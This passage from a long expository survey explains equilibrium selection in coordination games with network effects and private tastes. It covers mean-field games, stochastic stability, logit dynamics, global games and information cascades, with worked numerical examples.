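The proof does not cover an exactly even start. In simulations from such a start, the finite population settles on A or B with probability one half each. Chance also decides the winner in Arthur's model when there are equal numbers of each type.

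Cecchin and colleagues also found that the selected equilibrium minimises a joint cost, which is the sum of everyone's switching costs minus M²/2, where M is the final balance. In the example, this cost is −0.24 for the equilibrium at 95 per cent, −0.11 for the one at 8 per cent and 0.01 for the one at 47 per cent.

### Stability as a test

Hajek and Livesay studied a similar game in which players are penalized for every moment they spend outside the majority. The number of equilibria increases with the length of the game. A game of length T = 10 that starts from an even split and has no random switching has seven equilibria. In one, the population stays evenly split. In two, it moves steadily towards A or B, and in the other four the majority changes sides at least once before the end.

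The finite game again has only one equilibrium. When Hajek and Livesay simulated 400 players, with 200 starting in each state, the population moved towards A or B and did not swing back. They proved that, if players sometimes switch at random, any path that the finite games settle on as the number of players grows must be an equilibrium of the infinite game. They conjectured that this equilibrium must also be stable, meaning that if players' forecast is slightly off and they repeatedly replace it with the path their plans would produce, they return to the equilibrium.

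The evidence for this conjecture is mixed. In their tests, forecasts close to an equilibrium with one change of majority moved to an equilibrium with none. But some equilibria that they expected to be unstable appeared stable to very small errors, and they could not rule out numerical artefacts.

The equilibria that finite populations avoid are still approximate equilibria when the population is large. If everyone follows one of them, a player who deviates can gain only a little, and that gain goes to zero as N grows. Members of a population that started on one would therefore have little reason to leave it.

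In games where everyone has the same taste, the even split is unstable when the incentive to stay close to others is strong enough. Rezaei Lori and Grover (2026), in *Symmetry-breaking in a discrete-choice LQG mean-field game*, proved this for a population whose members move along a line towards one of two destinations and are penalised for deviating from the group's average position. In their numerical example, the even split is the only equilibrium while the penalty is below 13.78. Above that, it is unstable and there are two further equilibria in which most people choose the same destination (76 per cent of them at a penalty of 15).

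Vasal's players differ in taste, and this changes the result. At α = 0.1, suppose the population is evenly divided but people mistakenly expect A to have a lasting lead. A B-lover will switch only if she expects A's share to stay above about 53.4 per cent. If the expected share is lower, everyone follows private taste and the population stays evenly divided. The even split is therefore stable, as it was in the two-camp town. Both herds are also stable, so stability doesn't single out one of the three outcomes.

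### When the finite population has private tastes

Among games with a finite-population analysis, the closest to Vasal's is in *Polarization and coherence in mean field games* (Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti, 2021). The paper adds fixed private tastes to the game of Cecchin and colleagues. Half the players have a taste of +ε and half have −ε. At the final date, a player gets m plus her taste if she is in A, and the negative of that sum if she is in B. In the notation of the one-shot game, J = 1 and b = ε.

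The infinite population can have up to five equilibria. With ε = 0.52, T = 12 and 62.5 per cent of players starting in A, their equation gives final shares for A of about 99.5, 76, 50.3, 23 and 0.8 per cent. The finite game has only one equilibrium, but they could not prove which of the five it approaches, so they simulated it. Their main simulations used 30 players, which requires solving 1,024 equations, and others used 60.

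In every simulation, the finite population ended on the same side as the initial majority, but it did not always herd. With ε = 0.52 and 62.5 per cent starting in A, it ended with a moderate majority for A when T was small and a large one when T was intermediate. When T was larger still, it ended near an even split, although an equilibrium with nearly everyone in A exists and has a lower total cost.

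Dai Pra and colleagues conjecture that the initial majority determines which side wins, and that the group whose taste opposes that majority determines how lopsided the outcome is. Of the equilibria on the majority's side, the population would reach the one that is best for this group. For ε = 0.52, the conjecture implies that the outcome changes from herding to the split at T of about 8.9, which is within the range where the simulated populations changed.

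There may be a simpler explanation. The joint cost that Cecchin and colleagues used subtracts M²/2 where the total cost subtracts M², so a large majority lowers it less. Applied to the game with tastes, the joint cost also favours the split at T = 12, and the change comes at a T of about 8.3. The simulated populations change gradually around this point, so simulations of 30 players are probably too coarse to distinguish 8.3 from 8.9.

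Recent work supports the joint cost as a general rule, at least for some games. In *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, Cecchin and Dianetti (2026) proved that in a class of games where players respond to the population's average position, finite populations approach only equilibria that minimise a joint cost. In their symmetric examples where several equilibria tie for the minimum, the population reaches each with equal probability. They call the wider question of which equilibria large finite games approach "largely open", and count only two earlier examples with a full proof of convergence.

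### Games without a final date

Most of these selection results concern games that end at a known time, but Vasal's game never ends. In *Climb on the Bandwagon* (Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti, 2018), players have no private tastes and discount the future at rate λ. Switching reduces a player's payoff, and the reduction is smaller when a parameter called mobility is higher.

If mobility is at most λ²/8, the game has a single equilibrium from any starting balance, and any initial majority grows until everyone has joined it. If mobility is higher and the initial majority is small, the game has several equilibria. All of them end in consensus, but the majority may switch from one product to the other several times first. The threshold rises as players become more impatient (higher λ), so impatient players are more likely to have a single equilibrium. Patient players are more willing to act on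 a forecast that the majority will change.

When joining a large majority also costs more than leaving it, the population never reaches consensus in some equilibria. If switching costs are low enough, it can swing between A and B forever. People leave a large majority early because they expect others to leave soon, and leaving later would cost more. Strategic complementarity and foresight together therefore don't guarantee that a population settles on one product. The paper doesn't prove which of its equilibria a finite population would reach.

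### A finite version of Vasal's game

Assuming a finite population does not determine which equilibrium arises in Vasal's game, though it does in the work of Cecchin and colleagues. Suppose there are N players and each one's payoff depends on the shares of the others using A and B. If the others always use B, a player faces the same problem as in the infinite-population game, and at α = 0.1 she uses B too. If they always use A, she uses A. Both herds are therefore exact equilibria for every N, so letting N grow cannot eliminate either.

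Vasal's game lacks three features of Cecchin and colleagues' game. In theirs, players change state gradually and at a cost, which gives the existing majority an advantage, and there is a final date from which to work backwards. In Vasal's, everyone can switch to the other product in the next round at no cost, and the previous round's shares affect only tastes.

Cecchin and colleagues point out that when players choose from a finite set of actions, the N-player game can have several equilibria even if the game with infinitely many players has only one, and some of them may not approach that one as N grows. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) proves convergence for one class of N-player equilibria and leaves the general case open. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives a game whose infinite version has two equilibria. For large N, the finite version has one equilibrium approaching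 each of these and may have others that approach neither.

In a finite population, the split is more vulnerable than the herds because random changes in taste no longer cancel out exactly. If everyone follows private taste, the number of players who prefer A varies like the number of heads in N coin tosses. At α = 0.1, following taste stops being worthwhile when the share who prefer A falls outside 46 to 54 per cent. In a town of 1,000 people, that happens in roughly one round in 115, and if people respond by moving to the leading product, the town will soon herd. In a town of 10,000, it happens in about one round in 10^16, so the split would last longer than any real market.

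## Mistakes, shocks and private information: which outcome prevails

Vasal's game and the half-and-half town with tastes +b and −b can each end in either herd or in the split, and so far the outcome has depended only on expectations and starting points. Economists have tried to determine which outcome prevails by adding mistakes, drift in the products' relative quality, or slight differences in people's information to the basic game. In the half-and-half town, the standard version of each addition leads to nearly the same rule, under which the split prevails if J is below 2b and herding prevails if J is above 2b.

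### Counting the mistakes

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population that moves towards whatever currently pays better but is repeatedly disturbed by "mutations". Peyton Young published a similar theory of conventions in the same year. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), a population with very rare shocks is nearly always in one of the stochastically stable conventions.

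The outcome that prevails in the long run can be found by counting the mistakes needed to upset each one. If each person errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance that k particular people err together is ε^k. An outcome that takes 20 mistakes to upset therefore lasts far longer than one that takes 10, and the gap grows without limit as ε shrinks.

In a herd on A, the B-lovers are the first to want to leave, once A's share falls below 1/2 + b/(2J). This happens if a share 1/2 − b/(2J) of the town switches to B by mistake. In the split, A has half of the town, so if B-lovers making up a share b/(2J) of the town switch to A by mistake, the remaining B-lovers follow.

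| J | Share that must err to break a herd | Share that must err to break the split | The same in a town of 100 | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5b | 1/6 | 1/3 | 17 and 34 | the split |
| 2b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 26 and 26 | neither |
| 4b | 3/8 | 1/8 | 38 and 13 | herding |
| 10b | 9/20 | 1/20 | 46 and 6 | herding |

The earlier example town, with b = 1 and J = 2, is exactly on the boundary. In Vasal's payoff function, J > 2b means α is below 1/3, whereas a herd is an equilibrium of the one-shot game for any α up to 1/2. When herding prevails in the half-and-half town, the population spends half its time on each product in the long run.

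If the camps differ in size, the outcome that prevails is the one that takes the fewest mistakes in total to reach from all the others, counting each step once. Let s be the share of people who like A. The totals are 1 − s for the herd on A, s for the herd on B and 1 − b/J for the split. If most people like A, everyone ends up on A when J exceeds b/s.

| Share who like A | Herding on A prevails when J exceeds | The split stops being an equilibrium when J exceeds |
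|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2b (tied with herding on B) | never |
| 60% | 1.67b | 5b |
| 80% | 1.25b | 1.67b |

So a majority product can win in the long run well before the split becomes impossible. Neary (2012), in *Competing conventions*, analysed a game of this kind with two groups that prefer different conventions, and found that the outcome selected depends on the groups' sizes, the strength of their preferences and how quickly they adapt. None of these matters in standard models where everyone is alike. Becoming relatively larger or quicker to adapt never hurts a group. Rozzi (2021), in *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, let players pay to learn which group an opponent belongs to and then treat the two groups differently. The outcome then depends on information as well as group size and the strength of preferences.

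### Risk dominance and the potential function

When everyone has the same taste, counting mistakes gives the same answer as an older criterion, risk dominance. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks her opponent equally likely to do either thing. If everybody has a small taste θ for A, then A is the better choice when the expected balance is zero, so A is risk-dominant. Upsetting a herd on B takes mistakes by a share (1 − θ/J)/2 of the population, and upsetting a herd on A takes (1 + θ/J)/2, so A also prevails in the long run.

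Risk dominance gives no verdict in the half-and-half town, because an expected balance of zero leaves everyone with their private taste. A potential function does. This is a single quantity that rises by exactly as much as a person's payoff whenever that person alone changes product. Per head, it is

V = (average of θa) + Jm²/2

A person with taste θ who moves from B to A gains 2(θ + Jm), and in a large town the move changes V by that gain divided by the number of people. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises V, and the stable equilibria are the peaks of V. In a herd, the tastes +b and −b cancel out and V is J/2. In the split, m is 0 and V equals the mean absolute taste, which is b. The herd is the higher peak if J/2 > b, so the boundary is again J = 2b.

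The height of the peaks matters under a rule for mistakes that Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, in which players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. At each step, a randomly chosen player picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the payoff from that action (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, 2011). At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best response.

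Under this logit rule, the long-run probability of each arrangement of choices is proportional to e^(βNV), where N is the number of people. With 100 people, b = 1, J = 1.5, and β set so that people in the split err about once in a hundred choices, the split is more than 10^24 times as likely as the arrangement in which all 100 use A.

V also shows that the 2b threshold does not hold for every distribution of tastes. For any symmetric distribution, the herd beats the split when J/2 exceeds the mean absolute taste. When tastes are uniform between −b and b, that mean is b/2, so the herd beats the split when J exceeds b. The split is also unstable when J exceeds b, so the potential matters mainly for towns with few people near indifference.

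The term J/2 is half the average payoff in a herd, J, because V counts each pair of users once, whereas adding up payoffs counts each pair twice. When J is between b and 2b, the outcome with the higher average payoff therefore does not prevail.

The boundary also marks where the B-lovers would gain by leaving a herd on A as a group. Each gets J − b in the herd and would get b if they all left together, so they would gain exactly when J is below 2b. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that the standard theory can give unrealistic results where players expect groups to act together. In this town, group action would favour the same outcome as rare mistakes do, but would reach it much faster, because the B-lovers could agree once to leave instead of waiting for enough of them to err in the same week.

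### How long the wait is

Suppose J = 1.5b, everyone revises their choice once a week, and each choice is a mistake with probability 5 per cent. The split prevails in the long run, but a town that starts by herding on A may take a long time to reach it.

| People in the town | Mistakes needed in one week | Average wait for the herd to break |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 14 months |
| 100 | 17 | 2,000 years |
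| 1,000 | 167 | about 10^39 years |

The theory's long-run prediction is useful for the town of 20. Once the split forms, it lasts about 200,000 years on average, so a herd is in place for only about six weeks in every million. In a town of 1,000, nobody will ever see the herd break, so the town's starting point is a much better guide to its current behavior than the long-run prediction.

Auletta and colleagues make the same point about the logit rule. Its long-run distribution is unique, but it loses its appeal as a prediction if the time to reach it grows exponentially with the number of players. In a coordination game in which everyone affects everyone else and the two choices are equally good, a population that starts unanimous stays nearly unanimous for longer than any fixed power of the number of players. Auletta and colleagues call such long-lived states "metastable".

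The wait can be much shorter when people respond only to their neighbours. When Auletta and colleagues placed the players on a ring, the dynamics quickly approached a probability mixture of the two unanimous outcomes. If the two choices are equally good, the chance that everyone ends up on A nearly equals the share who started on it. If A is better, a fixed number of initial users, which need not grow with the population, is enough to bring that chance close to one. Sandholm surveys evolutionary models whose predictions do not depend on history and argues that those predictions are credible only in models with local interaction.

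These ring results assume that people have the same tastes. Pęski (2024), in *Random Utility Coordination Games on Networks*, let thresholds differ from person to person and removed mistakes. His "random-utility dominant" outcome is the share x that maximises the area between the 45-degree line and the curve of thresholds. For the payoffs used here, this is the same as maximising V. He proved that every large network in which no single neighbour matters much has an equilibrium close to this outcome, and that on some networks every equilibrium is close to it.

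Pęski simulated about 60,000 people with roughly 120 neighbours each. Thirty per cent always adopt, 30 per cent never do, and the remaining 40 per cent adopt if the share of their neighbours who have adopted reaches a threshold. If everyone responded to the whole population, adoption at 30 per cent and at 70 per cent would both be stable, and he found the same when neighbours were random. When people lived on a grid and each responded to the surrounding square of residents, nearly all the equilibria were close to 30 per cent adoption if the threshold was 55 per cent, and close to 70 per cent if it was 40 per cent.

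The grid matters because a district where adopters cluster can convert the district next door, and the change then travels as a wave. The stubborn people in Pęski's example start such waves. The half-and-half town has no stubborn people when J exceeds b, so a complete herd is still an equilibrium there on any network. A small share of stubborn B-lovers could make a herd on A much more fragile if J is below 2b, since in a large enough city some of them would live close together. Neary and Newton (2017), in *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, also studied people with different tastes on a network, with choices following the logit rule, and looked for conditions under which different tastes lead to different behaviour.

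### Different kinds of mistakes

The rule J > 2b depends on how people err. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that a suitable model of mistakes can select any of the equilibria. The half-and-half town illustrates their argument. Let J = 4b, so that breaking a herd takes three times as many mistakes as breaking the split. Suppose that people using the product they like err once in 10,000 choices, while B-lovers stuck on A choose B one time in ten. In a town of 100, the 38 mistakes that end the herd are then far more likely than the 13 that end the split, so the split prevails. It still prevails as both error rates shrink, provided that the larger remains the fourth root of the smaller.

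The two standard rules, equally likely mistakes and the logit rule, both give J > b/s when the camps have equally strong tastes, but they can disagree when the larger camp has the weaker tastes. Lim and Neary (2016) describe such a game in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. Fifteen people lean mildly towards A and prefer it if more than 42 per cent of the others use it. Five lean strongly towards B and prefer A only if more than 80 per cent of the others use it.

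When all mistakes are equally likely, everyone ends up on A, because moving from a herd on B to a herd on A takes fewer mistakes than the reverse. In a large population with these proportions, the move to A takes mistakes by 47 per cent of people, 42 per cent to reach the split and 5 per cent to leave it. The move to B takes 53 per cent, 20 to reach the split and 33 to leave it. Under the logit rule, everyone ends up on B, because V adds up the strength of people's tastes instead of counting people. With J = 1, the A-lovers' tastes are 0.16 each, or 2.4 in total, and the B-lovers' are 0.6 each, or 3 in total.

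Experiments can show which rule describes people better. Lim and Neary had 240 students play this game and two variants in groups of 20 for 200 rounds. More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round. The deviations were far from random. When A was the best response for everybody, the A-lovers deviated in 1 to 7 per cent of cases and the B-lovers in 18 to 35 per cent. Students who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while the others deviated 3 or 4 per cent of the time. Some said afterwards that they had meant to signal their unhappiness. The chance of deviating depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation, which fits neither standard rule.

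Persistent protest makes herds easier to break than either standard rule implies, because the mistakes no longer have to coincide by chance. In the extreme case where only people using a product they dislike ever deviate, the split prevails at every J, because everyone in the split uses the product they prefer. (Lim and Neary define this rule and note that nobody deviates in the split, yet in a footnote they give its prediction as everyone on B, which appears to be a slip.) The extreme rule is too strict, since all four groups in one of the games started close to the split and later left it.

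### When quality drifts and people rarely switch

Another approach replaces mistakes with shocks to the products themselves. In *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (2000), Frankel and Pauzner studied workers who choose between two sectors, each of which is more productive the more people work in it. Without shocks, the model has many equilibria. When they let the sectors' relative productivity follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, they found that only one equilibrium survives, so each path of productivity leads to only one path for the economy. Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner reached a similar result with small shocks in 2001.

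Guimaraes and Pereira (2014), in *Coordination with timing frictions and payoff heterogeneity*, extended the argument to people with different tastes. For the two apps, let h be A's quality advantage, added to everyone's taste θ, so that a person gets (θ + h)a + Jam at each moment. This advantage drifts at random, and each person gets a chance to switch only at random moments, on average δ times a year.

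If h is high enough, a person with a chance to switch chooses A even if she expects everyone after her to choose B. If h is low enough, she chooses B even if she expects everyone after her to choose A. Between these extremes the choice is not obvious, but it can be worked out by reasoning inward from them.

At the edge of the upper region, a person would be indifferent if everyone after her chose B. She can no longer reasonably expect that, because before her next chance to switch, h may drift up into the region where others are certain to choose A. She therefore strictly prefers A at the edge and slightly below it. Everyone can work this out, so the region in which people choose A grows, and the same reasoning applies at its new edge. Repeating the step lowers the edge to a limit, where people are indifferent given that everyone else uses the same boundary.

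To show that nothing else is possible, Guimaraes and Pereira slide a copy of that final boundary down into the region where everybody is certain to choose B. They then move the copy back up for as long as everyone below it is certain to choose B, stopping when someone on it is indifferent. That person and the person at the same adoption level on the original boundary expect the same pattern of future changes in h and in adoption. Unless the two boundaries coincide, h is always higher for the person on the original boundary, so they can't both be indifferent. This proof works for any number of types and any spread of tastes.

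The distance between the camps' boundaries depends on J and b. Suppose people care little about delay, and one of them expects everyone on A to leave at their first chance. Her own next chance comes, on average, no sooner than theirs, so on average only half of A's current users will still be there while she is committed. From any starting point, the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts of A's average share therefore differ by one half, or by 1 in the balance m. Expectations can thus shift θ + h + Jm by at most J, while an A-lover's taste exceeds a B-lover's by 2b. If J is below 2b, a B-lover is less willing to choose A than an A-lover is, whatever each of them expects.

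When people discount the future at rate ρ a year, Guimaraes and Pereira's condition becomes J < (2 + ρ/δ)b in this notation. For people who discount at 5 per cent and can switch once a year, the boundary is 2.05b.

When h drifts very slowly and J is below 2b, their formulas give separate cutoffs for the two camps. With half of the town on each app and very little discounting, A-lovers use A when h exceeds J/2 − b, and B-lovers use A only when h exceeds b − J/2. At J = 1.5b, these cutoffs are −0.25b and +0.25b, so if the apps are equally good, everyone uses the one they prefer. The town reaches this split from any starting point, because a B-lover who finds everyone on A switches to B at her first opportunity and expects other B-lovers to do the same.

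When J is above 2b, the camps use the same cutoff for at least some levels of adoption. In a later version, *Dynamic coordination among heterogeneous agents*, Guimarães and Pereira found that as the chances to switch become very frequent, the economy behaves almost as if everyone had the average taste. In the half-and-half town the average taste is zero, so nearly everyone uses whichever app is even slightly better and switches when the other becomes better.

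Current market share then has little influence. Suppose everyone has the same taste, h drifts very slowly, and A leads by m. The lead counts for only ρ/(ρ + 2δ) of its value, which is 2.4 per cent with a 5 per cent discount rate and one chance to switch a year. Even if everyone uses B, people start moving to A once its advantage exceeds about 0.024J. This is nearly the opposite of Arthur's lock-in, where a lead keeps growing in value and nobody can change products.

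Whether this applies to actual apps depends on how far quality can drift. The argument needs at least a remote chance that one app becomes so much better that people would choose it whatever others did. If J is large, a rival may be unable to gain such a lead, and then the argument has no starting point. The exact form of the drift matters less. In *Shocks and Business Cycles*, Frankel and Burdzy proved uniqueness in a model of booms and recessions for payoff shocks of any size, including seasonal shocks and shocks that tend to fade. Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2017), in *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions*, give a general version of the theory and apply it to network effects.

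### Slightly different information

Private information can start the same chain of reasoning without any drift. Kikuchi (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems*, distinguishes the tradition that uses shocks to the whole economy to select an equilibrium from the one that uses private information, known as global games. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied them to currency crises.

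Suppose that everyone chooses once, at the same time, without knowing A's quality advantage h exactly. Each person has a private estimate of h with a small random error. If everyone has the same taste, people choose A when their estimate is above some cutoff. Because the errors are random and she has little other information, a person whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks it is as likely to be the highest in town as the lowest or anywhere in between. She therefore regards every possible share of A-users as equally likely and expects a balance of zero, however accurate the estimates are. She is indifferent only if h + θ = 0, so the town chooses the risk-dominant product and the other equilibrium no longer exists.

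When J is below 2b, the two camps in the half-and-half town have separate cutoffs, and the A-lovers' cutoff is lower. An A-lover at her cutoff expects her own camp to divide evenly and all the B-lovers to use B, so the expected balance is −1/2 and she is indifferent at h = J/2 − b. By the same reasoning, a B-lover is indifferent at h = b − J/2. These are the same cutoffs as in the model with drifting quality. When J is above 2b, these formulas would put the A-lovers' cutoff above the B-lovers', which is impossible because A-lovers are always more willing to choose A. The cutoffs instead merge near h = 0, and the whole town herds on the better app.

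Tastes can be the private information too. Let each person's taste be the town's average taste plus a personal deviation, and let people know only their own taste. The average is uncertain, with standard deviation τ, and the personal deviations have standard deviation σ. If both follow bell curves, the equilibrium is unique whatever average people expect, provided that

J ≤ 1.25 × √((τ² + σ²)(2τ² + σ²)) / σ

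| Spread of personal deviations (σ) | Largest J with one equilibrium, average taste known (τ = 0) | Largest J with one equilibrium, average taste uncertain (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 17.9 |

In the middle column, people with more similar tastes are more likely to face several equilibria, as the slope test implies. In the last column, sufficiently similar tastes make several equilibria less likely. Each person's own taste is then her best evidence of what the others like, so a person at the cutoff expects the others to be divided about evenly, whatever their average taste is.

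This unique outcome need not involve herding. Let J = 2, σ = 0.1 and τ = 1, and suppose people expect no favourite. Everyone then follows their own taste. If average taste turns out to be 0.2 in favour of A, about 98 per cent of people like A and use it, and the other 2 per cent like B and use B.

Public information can bring the other equilibria back. In the same example, the equilibrium is unique only while τ is above about 0.32. If a reliable poll reduces the uncertainty about the average taste to 0.2 and shows no clear favourite, there are again equilibria in which almost everyone uses A or almost everyone uses B, because a person who has seen the poll learns little more about the crowd from her own taste. A published download chart may have the same effect, so the argument from private information is weakest for products whose popularity everyone can see.

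In *Similarity of Information in Games*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) study what kind of similarity lets people coordinate on the same strategy. One of their settings is a coordination game with private values, such as firms deciding whether to invest in a technology that each values differently. Holding the overall frequency of each type fixed, they call information more similar if, whatever a player's type, another player becomes more likely to have the same type and less likely to have each of the others. For games where the incentive to join rises in proportion to the number of others who join, they prove that a change in information preserves every symmetric equilibrium of every such game if and only if it makes information more similar in this sense.

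Two friends choosing between the apps illustrate the theorem. Each has a taste of +1 or −1 with equal probability and knows only their own, and J = 2. It is always an equilibrium for both to use A whatever their tastes, or for both to use B. Each following their own taste is an equilibrium only if the chance that the friends share a taste is at least 25 per cent. If that chance is at least 75 per cent, there is a fourth equilibrium, in which each uses the app they like less because they expect the other to do the same.

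A higher correlation between types does not have the same effect. Basak and colleagues give an example in which two depositors may run on a bank, and more correlated signals make the largest possible run harder to sustain. Correlation makes the depositors more likely overall to see similar signals, but it can make a depositor with a middling signal think the other is less likely to run. A stronger common component in the town's tastes could likewise remove equilibria without contradicting the theorem. As correlation rises, a person who likes A much more than average becomes less sure that others like it less than she does, so her information does not become more similar to theirs in the sense that the theorem requires.

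## Herding on information and herding on payoffs

A person who doesn't know which of two apps is better has a reason to follow the crowd even if she gains nothing from sharing an app with others, because earlier users may have known something she doesn't. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed how this can lead a whole population to adopt one product even when many members' private evidence favors the other.

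### How a cascade starts

People choose one at a time, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. To isolate herding on information, suppose there are no private tastes and no network effects. One of two apps, A and B, is worth 1 to everyone and the other is worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Each person has one private piece of evidence, such as a friend's review, which points to the better app with probability 0.7. Anyone who finds the odds even tosses a coin.

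The first person follows her evidence. The second person makes the same choice if his evidence agrees with it. If his evidence disagrees, the odds are even and he tosses a coin. Now suppose both chose A and the third person's evidence points to B. Her evidence cancels the first person's. The second person's choice is still slight evidence for A, since it came either from evidence for A or from a coin toss. The chance that A is better is 57 per cent, so she chooses A.

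The third person would have chosen A whatever her evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same problem and also chooses A, as does everyone after him, producing an information cascade.

If the first two people choose different apps, their evidence cancels and the third person decides as if they were first. Each pair fails to start a cascade with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the probability that none has started after ten people is 0.21⁵, or 0.04 per cent. As with Arthur's lock-in, a cascade eventually starts with probability one.

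| Accuracy of each person's evidence | Chance that the cascade is on the worse app | Chance of no cascade after ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 0.08% |
| 70% | 25% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.0006% |

A person deciding alone on evidence that is 70 per cent accurate would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so following the crowd helps only a little. If the first hundred people had pooled their evidence, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

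Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a cascade starts with probability one in a much wider class of cases. Suppose someone far down the line is still acting on her own evidence. Everyone before her must have done so too, because a cascade never ends by itself. Each earlier choice therefore carried some information, and by the law of large numbers, a long enough record of such choices almost certainly identifies the better app. Her own evidence can't outweigh that record, so she ignores it and a cascade begins. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence and that each could arise whichever app is better, which limits how strong any of them can be.

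### Unlimited evidence and different tastes

The result changes if there is no limit to how strong a person's evidence can be, as when it follows a bell curve. However lopsided the record is, someone may hold evidence that outweighs it, so a cascade never starts. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analysed this case by treating the public belief (the probability an observer would give to A being better) as a martingale, a quantity that stays the same on average from one step to the next.

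The public belief is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it must converge. It converges to the truth, because at any intermediate value each choice would still carry information and move it, and it can't converge to certainty in the wrong app. Anyone who then chose against the crowd would reveal evidence strong enough to outweigh everything before it, and the public belief would jump back to at least even odds. A belief that converges can make only finitely many such jumps, so from some point on everybody chooses the better app, even though nobody ignores their own evidence.

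Smith and Sørensen also let people differ in taste, so each type may settle on its own product. If all A-lovers end up on A, all B-lovers end up on B, and everyone ignores their evidence about quality, Smith and Sørensen would call this a pair of type-specific herds, but in terms of taste it is the split outcome.

Differing tastes can also stop learning altogether. Suppose one app is better for large groups and the other for private chats, but nobody is sure which is which. Half of the newcomers want group chats, half want private ones, and an observer can't tell them apart. Evidence that sends the first half to A sends the second half to B, so about half of all newcomers choose A whichever app is better for groups, and observers learn nothing from their choices. Equal halves are a special case, but Smith and Sørensen found that the problem, known as confounded learning, is robust. With unequal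 groups, the public belief can settle at a level where the share choosing A is again the same in either case, and some people of each type keep choosing each product forever.

### Ignoring taste and ignoring evidence

In a herd on payoffs, a person goes against her own taste. Mira uses A because other people do, and she would be worse off if they left. In a cascade, a person goes against her own evidence because she infers from other people's choices that A is probably better. Her payoff would not change if everyone else deleted A for reasons unrelated to its quality.

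A cascade is fragile however many people have joined it. In the example with 70 per cent accuracy, the public belief in A is 75 per cent when the cascade starts, and it stays there because later choices carry no information. Even after a million people have chosen A, a public report favouring B can restart learning, even if such reports are right only 58 per cent of the time and so are weaker than one user's private evidence. The next person whose evidence points to B will then choose B.

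Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with herds on payoffs, which they say become more robust as the number of adopters grows. That is true when payoffs depend on the number of users. When they depend on market share, a herd on A survives as long as B's quality advantage is no more than J − b, however many people have joined. Better news about B could still end the herd if it also changed what people expected one another to do.

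Public news also corrects cascades over time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, with information that is 75 per cent accurate, the chance that the thousandth person is in the right cascade is 81 per cent without public news, 86 per cent with one release of news on average, and 98 per cent with ten. If the releases continue indefinitely, people eventually settle on the better product. News doesn't correct a herd on payoffs in this way, because everyone may already know that the other product is better.

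They cite a New Mexico village as a possible example of a cascade that reversed. The share of growers there planting a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This fits the idea that new information can undo a trend quickly, but it is weaker evidence of a cascade, because people learned about the taste by eating the corn and not by watching their neighbours.

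An observer can learn little from the size of either kind of crowd. A cascade of a million users reveals no more than the choices of the two people who started it, and lock-in in Arthur's model need not reflect what most people prefer. A unanimous market looks the same in both cases, so experiments that control payoffs and evidence separately are the cleanest way to tell them apart. Watching others does not always produce a cascade. A survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, notes that social learning can pool information efficiently, whereas a cascade blocks learning completely.

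### A small network benefit added to a cascade

Now suppose that each earlier user of an app adds 0.01 to its worth. If the second person's evidence contradicts the first person's choice, he no longer flips a coin, because her app is worth slightly more. He copies her whatever his evidence, so his choice reveals nothing about it, and the third person is in the same position. Everybody copies the first person, and the herd is on the worse app 30 per cent of the time instead of 25.

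At first this is a herd on information, and a little news can still break it. Once A leads by more than 100 users, it becomes a herd on payoffs, and even a newcomer who is certain that B is better chooses A.

The network benefit also makes herding certain when there is no limit to how strong a person's evidence can be. If neither app ever got 100 users ahead, people's choices would keep revealing information until it was clear which app was better, and newcomers would then choose that app until its lead passed 100. So one app always wins, but it may be the worse one, because an early run of misleading evidence can put that app 100 users ahead first. Without the network benefit, people would eventually settle on the better app.

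### When a project needs everyone

In that example, people care only about earlier users. Dasgupta (1999), in *Social Learning with Payoff Complementarities*, studied a case in which people also care about what those after them choose. They decide in turn whether to invest in a project, whereas in the global games of the previous section everyone chooses at once. Each investor gains 1 if conditions are good and everyone invests, and loses c otherwise. Not investing pays zero. Each person has private evidence about conditions and sees the earlier decisions. Once one person refuses, nobody after them invests, because the project can no longer succeed.

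In any equilibrium where people might invest, each person needs no stronger evidence to invest than the person before. An earlier investment is good news about conditions, and it leaves one fewer person who could ruin the project by refusing. Dasgupta's example has four people, c = 1 and a 60 per cent prior chance of good conditions. Each person's evidence is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5 and a mean of 5 if conditions are good or 0 if they are bad.

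| Person | Lowest number at which they invest | Chance of refusing when conditions are good and everyone before them has invested |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.71 | 26% |
| Second | −2.57 | 7% |
| Third | −4.37 | 3% |
| Fourth | −5.46 | 2% |

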